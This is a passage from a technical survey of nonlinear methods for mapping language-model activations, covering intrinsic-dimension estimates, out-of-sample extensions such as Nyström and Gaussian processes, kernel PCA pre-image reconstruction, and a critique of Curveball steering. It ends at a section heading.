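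The result shows that latents with few dimensions can describe the activations better than single squared directions, and many of the examples are easy to interpret. It does not establish how many dimensions the model's own features have. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions on the latents to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the model uses these shapes.

### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

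Evidence about single concepts does not settle whether whole activations need a nonlinear method. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points from several curved sets, one for each concept present. If ten concepts each contribute a circle, and the circles lie in perpendicular planes, the activations have intrinsic dimension 10 and embedding dimension 20. A perfect nonlinear method would therefore need 10 coordinates where a linear one needs 20.

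Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension for six older models with activations of length 768 to 2,048. The data were about 1,800 activations per layer, from passages of Wikipedia text. One estimator, TWO-NN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_{i,1}$, and to its second-nearest, $r_{i,2}$:

$$\hat{k} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n \log\,(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

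Volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions, so a point's second-nearest neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than its nearest. An estimate of 20 dimensions means that the logarithm of the ratio of these two distances averages 0.05, so the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away.

| Model | Length of activation | Peak estimate, TWO-NN | Peak estimate, more neighbours |
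|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The last column comes from a similar estimator that uses more neighbours. Both estimates peak in the middle layers, and the one using more neighbours falls to between 11 and 17 by the last layer.

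Such different models could have similar values because of something about language or because of the sample. If 1,800 points uniformly fill a 20-dimensional ball, the point nearest the centre is typically about 69% of the way to the edge. Halving that distance would take about a million times as many points. The estimates therefore do not describe small neighbourhoods, which adds to the doubts Schulte and Rügamer raised about these methods.

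Even a reliable intrinsic dimension estimate of 20 would not imply curvature, because a flat 20-dimensional subspace also has intrinsic dimension 20. A better test compares the estimate with the number of principal components needed to capture nearly all the variance in the same activations. If that number were also 20, PCA would be enough. If it were 500, the activations would not fit in any small flat subspace, and a nonlinear method could in principle represent them with hundreds fewer coordinates.

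Mabrok also measured curvature more directly. He ran PCA on each activation's nearest neighbours and computed the share of variance outside the leading components, which was on the order of 0.00001 in all layers. Points on a circle would give this share if each neighbourhood covered only 0.4% of the circle, but 1,800 points in 20 dimensions are too sparse to form neighbourhoods that small. The result is therefore evidence against strong curvature, unless a few coordinates with very large variance dominate every neighbourhood and hide the rest.

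### Shortest paths and straight lines

Raval and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with their distortion test. For each of four concepts, including power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, they used an ensemble of variational autoencoders to measure distances along the data. If $J(z)$ is the matrix of a decoder's derivatives at the code $z$, a path $\gamma(t)$ between two codes has length

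$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top J(\gamma(t))^\top J(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt,$$

which is the length of the decoded path in activation space. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they found the shortest path and divided its length by the straight-line distance between the two codes. Many ratios were well above 1, and the distributions differed between concepts. Raval and colleagues conclude that a linear geometry describes activations poorly.

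The ratio divides a length in activation space by a distance between codes, which may be on a different scale. If the activations are perfectly flat and a linear decoder doubles every length, the ratio is 2 for all pairs. The paper's Appendix B defines the ratio in the same way and describes no normalisation. Training pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution whatever the scale of the activations, so multiplying every activation by ten could raise the ratios roughly tenfold.

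| Activations | Decoder | Ratio in the test | Ratio using distance in activation space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plane | Doubles all lengths | 2 | 1 |
| Flat plane | Triples one axis, keeps the other | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Semicircle of radius 1 | Code is the angle | 1 | 1 to 1.57 |

The test can therefore show distortion in a flat set and none in a curved one. The ratios also vary if the decoder stretches its axes unequally, so differences between concepts are not evidence of curvature either.

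Averaging over the ensemble may also mix unrelated parts of the set, because independently trained autoencoders can give the same activation different codes. According to the appendix, Raval and colleagues trained the autoencoders independently, each with its own encoder, and then averaged $J^\top J$ across decoders at the same code.

The ratio rose with curvature on artificial spheres of known radius, which suggests that it can track curvature when little else changes. A control with flat data at several scales would show whether it also responds to stretching, as the algebra implies.

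The simplest fix is to divide by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations. The ratio would then be 1 for any flat set without gaps, regardless of the decoder's scale. For a full circle, which is obviously curved, it would average only 1.17 over random pairs of points.

The repaired ratio could still exceed 1 when every feature is a direction. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and never occur together, so all activations lie on two rays from the origin. The shortest path along the data between points one unit out on each ray passes through the origin and has length 2. The straight line between them has length 1.41, so the ratio is also 1.41, and sparse linear features can look more distorted than a circle.

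Raval and colleagues also argue for nonlinear structure, using pairs of activations with and without a behaviour. They clustered the activations without the behaviour and, for each cluster, computed the average difference between those activations and their partners. These differences pointed in directions far from the overall average difference. Flat data can produce the same pattern if the two members of a pair share only part of their variation. For example, if a cluster lies four units to one side of the mean and its partners lie only two units to that side, the difference shifts two units the other way. Repeating the analysis on simulated flat data with the same correlation between partners would show how much of the variation in these differences is left for curvature to explain.

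## Whether the map can place an input it was not fitted on

A compressed map is useful on new data only if it gives sensible coordinates to activations outside the sample it was fitted on. Linear PCA computes coordinates for any activation with one fixed matrix. Kernel PCA, Isomap and diffusion maps take their coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix that has a row for each fitting point but none for a new activation. An *out-of-sample extension* is a rule that computes the new activation's coordinates without solving the eigenvalue problem again.

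### The Nyström extension

For kernel PCA, the rule follows from the way the components were derived. Each component is a direction $v = \sum_i \alpha_i\tilde\phi(x_i)$ in kernel space, with $\alpha = a/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $a$ is an eigenvector of length one of the centred kernel matrix. The coordinate of a new activation $x$ is its inner product with $v$:

$$z(x) = v\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\tilde k(x_i,x),$$

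where $\tilde k(x_i,x)$ is the kernel value, centred like an entry of the kernel matrix. All the averages run over the fitting points, so the old mean stays in place when new data arrive, as it does in PCA. For a fitting point, the formula returns $\sqrt{\lambda}\,a_i$, its original coordinate.

For diffusion maps, start from the eigenvector equation $P\psi = \lambda\psi$. Its $i$-th row is $\psi(i) = \frac1\lambda\sum_j P_{ij}\psi(j)$, so each point's coordinate is an average of all the coordinates, weighted by the probabilities of stepping to them and divided by $\lambda$. A new activation also has step probabilities, namely its kernel values divided by their sum. Substituting them gives

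$$\psi(x) = \frac1\lambda\sum_j \frac{k(x,x_j)}{\sum_m k(x,x_m)}\,\psi(j).$$

Both formulas are cases of the *Nyström extension*, which *Out-of-Sample Extensions for LLE, Isomap, MDS, Eigenmaps, and Spectral Clustering* (Bengio, Paiement and colleagues, 2003) applies to a family of methods. In Isomap, a new point could create shortcuts between old points and change the path lengths between them. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by letting a path start at the new point but then pass only through fitting points. This gives the same formula that de Silva and Tenenbaum use to place points that are not landmarks.

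### What the formula assumes

Anyone can compute $z(x)$ for any $x$. Treating it as an estimate of something beyond the sample requires an assumption about where $x$ came from. Bengio, Delalleau and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Eigenfunctions Links Spectral Embedding and Kernel PCA*, assume that the fitting points are independent draws from a density $p$. As the sample grows, sums over it approach integrals, and the eigenvector equation approaches

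$$\int \tilde k(x,y)\,f(y)\,p(y)\,dy = \lambda f(x).$$

The solutions $f$ are called eigenfunctions. For a bounded kernel, the Nyström coordinates provably converge to these eigenfunctions as $n$ grows, if they converge at all. But the equation includes the density $p$, so data from a different density have different eigenfunctions, while a frozen map continues to estimate those of the original density.

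The result also guarantees little where $p$ is close to zero. The eigenfunctions minimise an average squared error over pairs of points drawn from $p$, and inputs that are very rare under $p$ hardly affect this average. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a finite sample, the criterion does not depend on the values a solution takes outside the fitting set. The Nyström formula gives one of many functions that agree on the sample.

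There is still a reason to prefer it. Let $z_i$ be the vector of coordinates of fitting point $i$, and choose the new point's coordinates $y$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\tilde k(x,x_i) - y\cdot z_i\big)^2.$$

Bengio and colleagues show that the Nyström formula places a new point where its inner products with the old points best match its similarities to them. If the new point has almost no similarity to any of them, those similarities provide little basis for placing it.

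### Three fitting points

Take fitting activations with a single entry each, −1, 0 and 1, and the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$. The leading eigenvector is $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt2$ with eigenvalue 0.865, and it holds 79% of the variance in kernel space. By symmetry the centring terms cancel, so the size of the coordinate is

$$|z(x)| = \frac{\left|e^{-(x-1)^2/2} - e^{-(x+1)^2/2}\right|}{\sqrt{2\times0.865}}.$$

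The inputs 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 get coordinates of size 0.42, 0.66, 0.45 and 0.008. The size grows with $x$ up to about 1.2 and then falls. The map therefore gives an input at 2 the same coordinate as one at 0.54, and it places an input at 4 almost exactly where it places the middle fitting point.

The component omitted from this plot, with eigenvalue 0.236, would separate them. Its coordinates are 0.56 for 2 and −0.20 for 0.5, and 0.27 for 4 and −0.40 for the middle point. The reconstruction error in kernel space also differs between 0.5 and 2. But someone who fitted the map to three points and kept one component because it held most of the variance would have no reason to suspect a problem from the coordinates alone.

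### Inputs far from the sample

With a Gaussian kernel, every distant input ends up at the same place. All the values $k(x_i,x)$ go to zero, and the only terms left in the formula are averages over the fitting sample. If $r_i$ is the average of row $i$ of the kernel matrix, the coordinate tends to

$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}\sum_i a_i r_i,$$

which doesn't depend on $x$. A map fitted on film reviews could therefore send legal contracts and source code to the same point, even if the network represents them very differently. "Distant" here means several kernel widths from every fitting point. Suppose a user sets the width to the typical distance between activations. A new activation three times that far from all the others has kernel values of only 0.011.

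With a polynomial kernel, the coordinates of a distant input can instead become very large. Let $x = tu$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $t$ is large. Each kernel value $(t\,u\cdot x_i + c)^q$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $q$, so the coordinates can grow as fast as $t^q$. In the earlier example with the same three points and the kernel $(xy+1)^2$, a new input $x$ has coordinates $\sqrt2\,x$ and $x^2 - \tfrac23$. At $x = 4$ these are 5.66 and 15.3, while no fitting point exceeds 1.41 in size on the first coordinate, which is the leading component, or 0.67 on the second.

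An unfamiliar input at least stands out on such a map. But with the degree-three kernel that Raval and colleagues consider for steering, doubling an activation's distance from the mean can multiply a coordinate by eight, so even a harmless change in scale may look large.

With the cosine kernel, $x$ and $10x$ get the same coordinates, so the map cannot show a shift that changes only the length of the activations.

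A diffusion map places distant inputs near or beyond the edge of the map. As $x$ moves away in some direction, the gap between its squared distances to any two fitting points grows, unless the two are equally far along that direction. Nearly all the step probability then goes to the nearest fitting point, and the formula returns each of that point's coordinates divided by the corresponding eigenvalue. In the three-point example the eigenvalue is 0.496, so an input far to the right gets about twice the coordinate of the fitting point at 1. For a component with eigenvalue 0.1, the factor would be ten.

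| Leading coordinate (size) | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 4 | Very large x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA, Gaussian | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Kernel PCA, $(xy+1)^2$ | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 5.66 | grows without limit |
| Diffusion map, scaled so that 1 gets 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 1.59 | 1.95 | 2.01 |

Long and Ferguson (2017), in *Landmark Diffusion Maps (L-dMaps)*, give the rule of thumb that the extension is accurate for new points within about one kernel width of the surface on which the sample lies, and poor beyond that. When a new point is about 39 kernel widths from every fitting point, double-precision arithmetic rounds all the kernel values to zero, and the diffusion formula divides zero by zero. Subtracting the smallest squared distance from all the squared distances before taking exponentials avoids this without changing the answer, but it also removes the only warning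 that the input was far away.

In one dimension, an input can leave the sample's range only by moving left or right. Real activations have many dimensions, and a new kind of text may well move them in directions in which the sample doesn't vary at all. Suppose the sample mean is at the origin and a new activation moves a distance $h$ at right angles to every fitting point. Its squared distance to each fitting point rises by $h^2$, and its inner products with them don't change.

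| Map | Input multiplied by a growing factor | Input displaced at right angles to the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | Grows in proportion | No change |
| Kernel PCA, polynomial | Grows with a power of the factor | No change |
| Kernel PCA, cosine | No change | Tends to one fixed point |
| Kernel PCA, Gaussian | Tends to one fixed point | Tends to the same fixed point |
| Diffusion map | Tends to the nearest point's coordinates divided by the eigenvalue | No change |

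This displacement does not change the diffusion map coordinate, because the factor $\exp(-h^2/2\sigma^2)$ cancels when the kernel values are divided by their sum. The unchanged coordinate is appropriate if the displacement is irrelevant to the feature of interest, but misleading if the activation is now something quite different.

Isomap can also mistake a new point's distance from the curve for distance along it. Suppose the three fitting points lie on a line in a plane, at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and each is linked to its single nearest neighbour. A new point at $(1, h)$ connects to the sample through (1, 0), so its path to every other point is $h$ longer than the path from (1, 0), and the formula gives it the coordinate $1 + h$. A new point at $(0, h)$ gets 0, so the same sideways step changes the coordinate at the end of the line but not in the middle.

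### Projection and restricted reconstruction

The Nyström formula matches a new point's similarities to the old points but leaves out its similarity to itself, $\tilde k(x,x)$, which is its squared distance from the sample mean in kernel space. Bengio and colleagues omitted this term deliberately. *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data* (Trosset, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that including it is a different strategy.

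*Projection* fixes the subspace and projects the new point onto it. *Restricted reconstruction* fixes only the distances between the old points and redoes the fit with the new point included. In one example, the two fitting points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which PCA reduces to the coordinates −1 and 1, and the new point is (0, 9). Projection puts the new point at 0, midway between the two old points, although it is about nine units from each. Restricted reconstruction can tilt the axis towards the new point and puts it at 8.99 or −8.99, which fit equally well. Refitting without any restriction would give both old points the same coordinate, −3, and the new one 6.

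In the kernel version, restricted reconstruction chooses $y$ to minimise

$$2\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\tilde k(x,x_i) - y\cdot z_i\big)^2 + \big(\tilde k(x,x) - y\cdot y\big)^2.$$

Without the last term, this is the Nyström criterion. Trosset and colleagues show that nearly all the well-known out-of-sample extensions, including those for kernel PCA and landmark points, are projections.

With one component, setting the derivative to zero leaves a cubic equation,

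$$y^3 + \big(\lambda - \tilde k(x,x)\big)\,y - \lambda z(x) = 0,$$

where $z(x)$ is the Nyström coordinate. For the three-point Gaussian example, the inputs 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 now get 0.45, 0.67, 0.85 and 0.88. They are in the right order, and 2 no longer looks like 0.5. (The value for 1 differs slightly from its original 0.66 because one component cannot reproduce the point's full distance from the mean.)

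Restricted reconstruction can show that an input is unfamiliar, but it cannot recover the input's direction once the kernel has lost it. For an input at 4, a placement at −0.87 fits almost as well as one at 0.88, because the kernel retains almost no information about which side the input is on. Much further out, the coordinate's magnitude stays at 0.88 however far the input moves.

Trosset and colleagues argue that the right strategy depends on whether the differences missing from the old map matter to the analyst. In their own applications they generally prefer restricted reconstruction, partly because it can place several new points jointly. Projection would put new points at (0, 9) and (0, −9) in the same spot, although they are 18 units apart.

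Projection seems the better choice for tracking a feature of a network. A coordinate that measures praise in film reviews should not jump to 8.99 because a book review differs in some unrelated respect. Restricted reconstruction makes more sense for a plot meant to reveal unfamiliar inputs.

### Landmarks and wider kernels

The Nyström formula compares each new activation with all $n$ fitting points. A map fitted on $m$ landmarks needs only $m$ comparisons, which matters when activations arrive continuously. Long and Ferguson choose landmarks so that every fitting point lies within about one kernel width of a landmark, and every landmark within one width of another. On simulations of two molecules, this made placing new points up to 50 times faster, with errors below 4% relative to a diffusion map of the full data. Their rule only ensures that the landmarks cover the fitting sample. Activations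 from a new kind of text can be far from all the landmarks, and using landmarks leaves fewer nearby points to compare them with.

*Geometric harmonics* is a method for extending any function on the sample, including the coordinates of a diffusion map, to new points. *Multi-Sensor Fusion via Reduction of Dimensionality* (2012) uses a narrow kernel to build the map, because it captures fine structure, and a wider one to extend the coordinates to points further from the data.

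Extending the Gaussian coordinates of the three fitting points with a kernel twice as wide gives 0.93 at 2 and 0.47 at 4. The coordinate still turns back, but at about 2.1 instead of 1.2. Wide kernels also have many tiny eigenvalues, and dividing by them magnifies small errors. *From partial data to out-of-sample parameter and observation estimation with Diffusion Maps* (2023) therefore drops every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below a chosen fraction of the largest. The extension may then no longer agree with the original coordinates at the fitting points, according to Barkan, Weill and Averbuch in *Gaussian Process Regression for Out-of-Sample Extension* (2016).

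### Gaussian processes

Barkan and colleagues treat placement as a regression problem. Given the fitting activations and one of their coordinates, collected in a vector $y$, a Gaussian process predicts the coordinate of a new activation along with a variance:

$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top(K+s^2I)^{-1}y, \qquad \operatorname{var}(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top(K+s^2I)^{-1}k_x.$$

Here $k_x$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the fitting points, and $s^2$ is the assumed noise variance in the coordinates. If $s$ is zero and $y$ is an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $K^{-1}y = y/\lambda$ and the prediction becomes $k_x^\top y/\lambda$, which is the Nyström formula for an uncentred kernel. Nyström is therefore the special case with no noise and a kernel fixed in advance, whereas a Gaussian process can tune the noise and the kernel width to predict held-out points.

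The tuned prediction still tends to a constant far from the data, but the variance shows when this has happened. In the three-point example without noise, the variance is 0.02 at 0.5, 0.52 at 2, and almost at its maximum of 1 at 4. It therefore distinguishes 0.5 from 2, which have nearly the same predicted coordinate. It also rises when an activation moves at right angles to the sample. However, once the kernel and noise are fixed, the variance depends only on distances between activations, so it will not rise if the network starts using a familiar region of activation space for something else.

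### Learned maps, t-SNE and UMAP

A neural network can also learn to place new points. *Diffusion Nets* (2015) trains one to produce diffusion-map coordinates, after which the user can discard the fitting data. Parametric t-SNE and parametric UMAP replace each free position $y_i$ with a network's output $g(x_i)$ and train the network to minimise the usual t-SNE or UMAP objective, so they don't need precomputed coordinates. Once the network is trained, placing a new activation takes a single pass through it.

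Training constrains the network only on the sample. In the three-point example, the function $0.66x$ fits the Gaussian coordinates of the fitting points perfectly, and so does the same function held constant beyond −1 and 1. ReLU networks can represent both. At 4, the first gives 2.63 and the second gives 0.66.

The map is less reliable in directions in which the sample doesn't vary. With plain gradient descent, each update to the first layer's weights is a combination of the fitting activations. The weights for any direction at right angles to all of these activations are never updated, so they keep their random starting values. Two networks with different seeds can then agree on every fitting point but send a shifted activation to different places. Penalising large weights reduces this effect because it shrinks the weights for those directions too.

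The other way to add a point to a t-SNE map is to hold the old points fixed and move the new one until it minimises its own part of the objective. This resembles restricted reconstruction, but it doesn't make distant inputs look distant. A displacement at right angles to the sample cancels here too, so the new point lands among its nearest neighbours, however far away they are.

### Errors on new data

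The Nyström formula works well on data like the fitting sample. Bengio and colleagues tested it on 698 synthetic face images of 4,096 pixels each, using Isomap and three other methods to produce two-dimensional maps. They removed one image at a time, placed it with the formula, and compared that position with its position when it was included in the fit. For comparison, they measured how far positions moved when they replaced some of the other images with different ones from the same collection. Placing an image by formula usually shifted its position no more than replacing about 2% of the sample, or roughly 14 images, did.

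*Limit theorems for out-of-sample extensions of the adjacency and Laplacian spectral embeddings* (Levin, Roosta and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for maps of networks such as social graphs. If a new node comes from the same random model as the old ones, the error in its position shrinks at the same rate as the errors for the original nodes, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The paper adds that little earlier work had compared a point's out-of-sample and in-sample positions.

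Barkan and colleagues compared five extensions across several maps and data sets, fitting on 5% to 80% of the points. The Gaussian process had the lowest error in most cases, followed by the method from *PCA-Based Out-of-Sample Extension for Dimensionality Reduction* (Aizenbud, Bermanis and Averbuch, 2015), which places a new point using the fitting points around it. Some errors rose as the fitting set grew, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to outliers or unstable maps. They also computed each map on the full data set before hiding any points, so the "correct" positions already reflected the test points. Random splits like these show how well a method fills gaps in the sample without any distribution shift.

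One of their experiments did involve unfamiliar inputs. They fitted a two-dimensional diffusion map to records of network traffic, each with 14 measurements, and used the Gaussian process variance to distinguish attacks from normal activity with more than 99% accuracy. High accuracy means less if one class is much more common than the other. The result supports using the variance as a warning, but it doesn't measure whether the map placed the attacks sensibly.

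That is harder to measure than error on a random split, because these tests take the correct position from a map that includes the new point, and under a shift that map may change, as it did when the point at (0, 9) made both old points coincide. Labels would give a more direct test. A researcher could fit a map to the activations for dates in sentences about birthdays, freeze it, place the activations for dates in news reports on it, and check whether each one lands near the same date from the birthday sentences.

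## Whether compressed coordinates can be turned back into activations

Researchers often need to turn coordinates back into activations, as well as the reverse. To see what a coordinate tracks, they can vary it and look at the resulting activations. To test whether the model uses it, they have to put a changed activation back into the model. The conversion is easy in linear PCA, because $\hat{x} = \mu + Uz$ gives an activation for any list of coordinates. In kernel PCA, a list of coordinates specifies a point in kernel space, and usually no activation maps to that point.

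### Points without a pre-image

A *pre-image* of a point in kernel space is an activation that maps to that point. The earlier example with fitting points −1, 0 and 1 and the kernel $(xy+1)^2$ shows why most points lack one. An input $x$ has the coordinates $(\sqrt2\,x,\ x^2-\tfrac23)$, so the inputs trace out a parabola, and only points on the parabola have a pre-image. The sample mean in kernel space, at (0, 0), is not on the parabola, and neither is the midpoint between the kernel-space points of any two different inputs.

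The mismatch is far larger with real activations, since activations of length 768 fill at most a 768-dimensional surface in the 295,296-dimensional space of the kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$. In *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces*, Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues describe the points of the Gaussian kernel's space as sums of Gaussian bumps with arbitrary weights. Only a single bump centred on an activation has a pre-image. Dropping components generally turns an input's single bump into a weighted sum of many, so compression alone can leave an activation's point in kernel space without a pre-image.

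A pre-image need not be unique. For example, the kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$ maps $x$ and $-x$ to the same point. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, prove that a point has at most one pre-image if the kernel space contains the linear functions. A polynomial kernel with a positive constant meets this condition.

### The fixed-point iteration

Mika and colleagues look for the activation $\hat{x}$ whose image lies closest to the compressed point. After centring, that point is a combination of the mapped fitting points, $\sum_i \gamma_i\phi(x_i)$, whose weights $\gamma_i$ sum to one. Under a Gaussian kernel every mapped activation has length one, so minimising the distance amounts to maximising the inner product $\sum_i\gamma_i k(\hat{x},x_i)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

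$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\,k(\hat{x},x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i\,k(\hat{x},x_i)}.$$

The unknown $\hat{x}$ appears on both sides. One starts from a guess, computes the right-hand side, and repeats until the answer stops changing.

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is always a weighted combination of the activations used for fitting. The weights sum to one, though some may be negative, and activations far from $\hat{x}$ contribute little. If a new activation has shifted in a direction orthogonal to the whole sample, the reconstruction omits that shift, as it would with linear PCA. But linear PCA can reproduce large shifts along the directions it keeps, while the Gaussian fixed point tends to stay near the sample.

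The three fitting points with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 show the effect, even with both components kept. An input at 2 comes back as 1.23, and an input at 4 as 0.74. If the iteration starts at −1, it stops at a local optimum and returns −0.70 for the input at 4. Mika and colleagues suggest restarting from another point when the denominator gets too small, which addresses numerical problems but doesn't guarantee the best answer.

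### Distances and regression

Kwok and Tsang, in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, avoid iterating. They compute the distance $\tilde d_i$ in kernel space from the compressed point to each fitting point, then convert it to a distance in activation space. For the Gaussian kernel the conversion is

$$d_i^2 = -2\sigma^2\log\big(1-\tilde d_i^{\,2}/2\big).$$

They then take the ten nearest points used for fitting and find the position among them that best matches these distances, much as a GPS receiver calculates its location from its distances to satellites. This requires only linear algebra.

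On noisy handwritten digits, with 300 training images per digit, the distance method reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.36 decibels and the fixed-point iteration reached 5.90. With 60 images per digit, the gap was only 0.14 decibels. The result for the polynomial kernel of degree three matters more for steering. Kwok and Tsang could not get the corresponding iteration to converge for this kernel, even after repeated restarts, but their distance method worked. However, their method needs a one-to-one conversion between the two spaces, which polynomial kernels of even degree don't provide.

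Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf, in *Learning to Find Pre-Images*, treat the problem as regression. Every fitting activation is a known pre-image of its own coordinates $z_i$, so a model can learn the map from coordinates to activations. They use kernel ridge regression,

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i\,\kappa(z,z_i),$$

where $\kappa$ is a kernel on the coordinates, and the vectors $\beta_i$ minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Once trained, the map places any point in one step.

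Bakır and colleagues warn that the method can fail on points that the training data represent poorly, such as a linear combination of mapped points that lies far from the training points. A strongly steered activation can be such a point.

The widely used Python library scikit-learn implements this inverse. Its source code (*_kernel_pca.py*) reuses the kernel from the original fit and sets the penalty to 1 by default. With three fitting points, that default is much too strong and returns the fitting point at 1 as 0.37, whereas a penalty near zero returns it correctly. The same penalty matters less in a large sample.

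N'konzi and Klus offer a simpler map. Component $j$ is a weighted sum of centred fitting points in kernel space, with weights $\alpha_{ij}$. They apply the same weights to the centred activations themselves:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^p z_j w_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_{ij}\,(x_i-\mu).$$

With a linear kernel, this method gives the PCA reconstruction, which the distance method and ridge regression are not guaranteed to recover. If all components are kept, it exactly reconstructs every activation used for fitting. The method uses an affine function to map coordinates back to activations, although the coordinates are nonlinear functions of the activations.

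### Reconstructing unfamiliar inputs

All four methods reconstruct the fitting points well and distant inputs badly. The table uses −1, 0 and 1 as the fitting points and a Gaussian kernel with width 1. Both components are kept, the distance method uses all three points, and the ridge penalty is close to zero.

| Input | Fixed point | Distance method | Ridge regression | N'konzi and Klus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
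| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Linear PCA with one component would return all four inputs unchanged. Three of the nonlinear methods map an input at 4 back to almost exactly the middle fitting point. A better inverse could not fully fix this, because distant inputs have nearly identical Gaussian coordinates.

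Pulling inputs back towards the sample is useful when they deviate from it because of noise. Mika and colleagues fitted linear and kernel PCA to 3,000 digit images and added noise to 500 others. With the best number of components for each method, the mean squared distance between the reconstructions and the clean originals was 1.6 times as large for linear PCA as for kernel PCA. On images without added noise, linear PCA was more accurate once it had more than about ten components. Its reconstruction of a handwritten three resembled that particular three, while kernel PCA's resembled a typical one.

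Even the advantage on noisy images may depend on the training sample. When Bakır and colleagues trained on only 100 digits, linear PCA had a mean squared error of 13.8, while kernel PCA had 29.2 with the learned inverse and 31.6 with gradient descent. They still judged the kernel reconstructions better by eye. A cleaner-looking reconstruction is not necessarily better for studying a network. If a new kind of text moves an activation away from the training sample, a researcher may want to see that deviation rather than have it removed.

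### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues use an approximate inverse to change a language model's behaviour. Their method, Curveball steering, starts with activations from contrasting pairs of responses, such as one that seeks power and one that doesn't. They fit kernel PCA with a polynomial kernel and compute each class's mean coordinates. The steering direction $\hat{u}$ is the difference between the two means, scaled to length one.

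While the model generates text, the method changes the activation $x$ at the last token. Write $e(x)$ for its kernel PCA coordinates and $g$ for the approximate inverse. The steps are:

1. Compute $e(x)$ and its reconstruction $g(e(x))$.
2. Store the residual, $r = x - g(e(x))$.
3. Move the coordinates to $e(x)+\alpha\hat{u}$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength.
4. Convert the new coordinates to an activation and add the residual back.

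The model continues its computation from

$$x' = g\big(e(x)+\alpha\hat{u}\big) + r.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this gives $x' = x$ exactly, however much information the inverse loses, so undamaged output without steering is not evidence of a good inverse. Even an inverse that returned the same activation for every input would leave the output undamaged at $\alpha = 0$, although steering with it would have no effect at any strength. Including the residual is still sensible, because it preserves whatever the 20 components leave out.

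Substituting the residual gives

$$x' = x + \big[g(e(x)+\alpha\hat{u}) - g(e(x))\big].$$

With the map of N'konzi and Klus, the bracket equals $\alpha\sum_j \hat{u}_j w_j$, which is the same vector for every activation, so Curveball steering would be ordinary linear steering. Kernel PCA alone therefore does not make the path curve, and the inverse must be nonlinear too.

A straight step in kernel space may not follow the curve the data lie on, even when a nonlinear inverse maps it back to activations. Suppose a model spaces the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a researcher steers from Tuesday to Friday. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days. In the kernel space of $(x\cdot y+1)^2$, the point halfway between the two days has this same midpoint as its closest pre-image. Keeping only the two leading components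 moves the pre-image out to 0.36 from the centre, still far from the circle. Ridge regression on those two coordinates with the same kernel produces a linear inverse, because the quadratic terms cancel by symmetry, so the path is straight again. More components or a different inverse may do better.

An older experiment on digits used the same idea. In a later version of *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, Kwok and Tsang (2004) drew straight lines in kernel space between the centres of digit clusters and computed pre-images of points along them. The intermediate images looked better than a simple cross-fade, but they advised caution because such pre-images can fall outside the data distribution.

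### Steering on artificial spheres

Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on data with known curvature. They placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions with a random linear map, and added a little noise. The sphere's radius was $10/\kappa$, with the curvature $\kappa$ ranging from 0.1 to 20. They compared Curveball with linear steering along the difference between the class means, at strengths from 0 to 20.

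Linear steering and Curveball performed similarly below a curvature of 2. Above about 8, linear steering pushed points far from the data. Above 10, Curveball's steered points deviated from the data about a third as much as linear steering's. Curveball also matched or beat linear steering at approaching the target class in 72.9% of the combinations of curvature and steering strength.

The choice of inverse probably accounts for part of this. On the artificial data, Raval and colleagues used a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages the fitting activations with weights

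$$w_i(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

These weights are all positive, so the average lies between the points used for fitting, and even strong steering can't move the result beyond them, except by the fixed residual. A linear step has no such limit, and a large one overshoots the high-curvature spheres most because they are also the smallest. Linear PCA with the same inverse would be a fairer comparison, because it would separate the benefit of the kernel from the benefit of averaging.

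The strength $\alpha$ is also a distance in activation space for linear steering but a distance in kernel PCA coordinates for Curveball, so comparisons at equal strength are hard to interpret. The breakdown of linear steering at high strength is still a real effect.

### Steering language models

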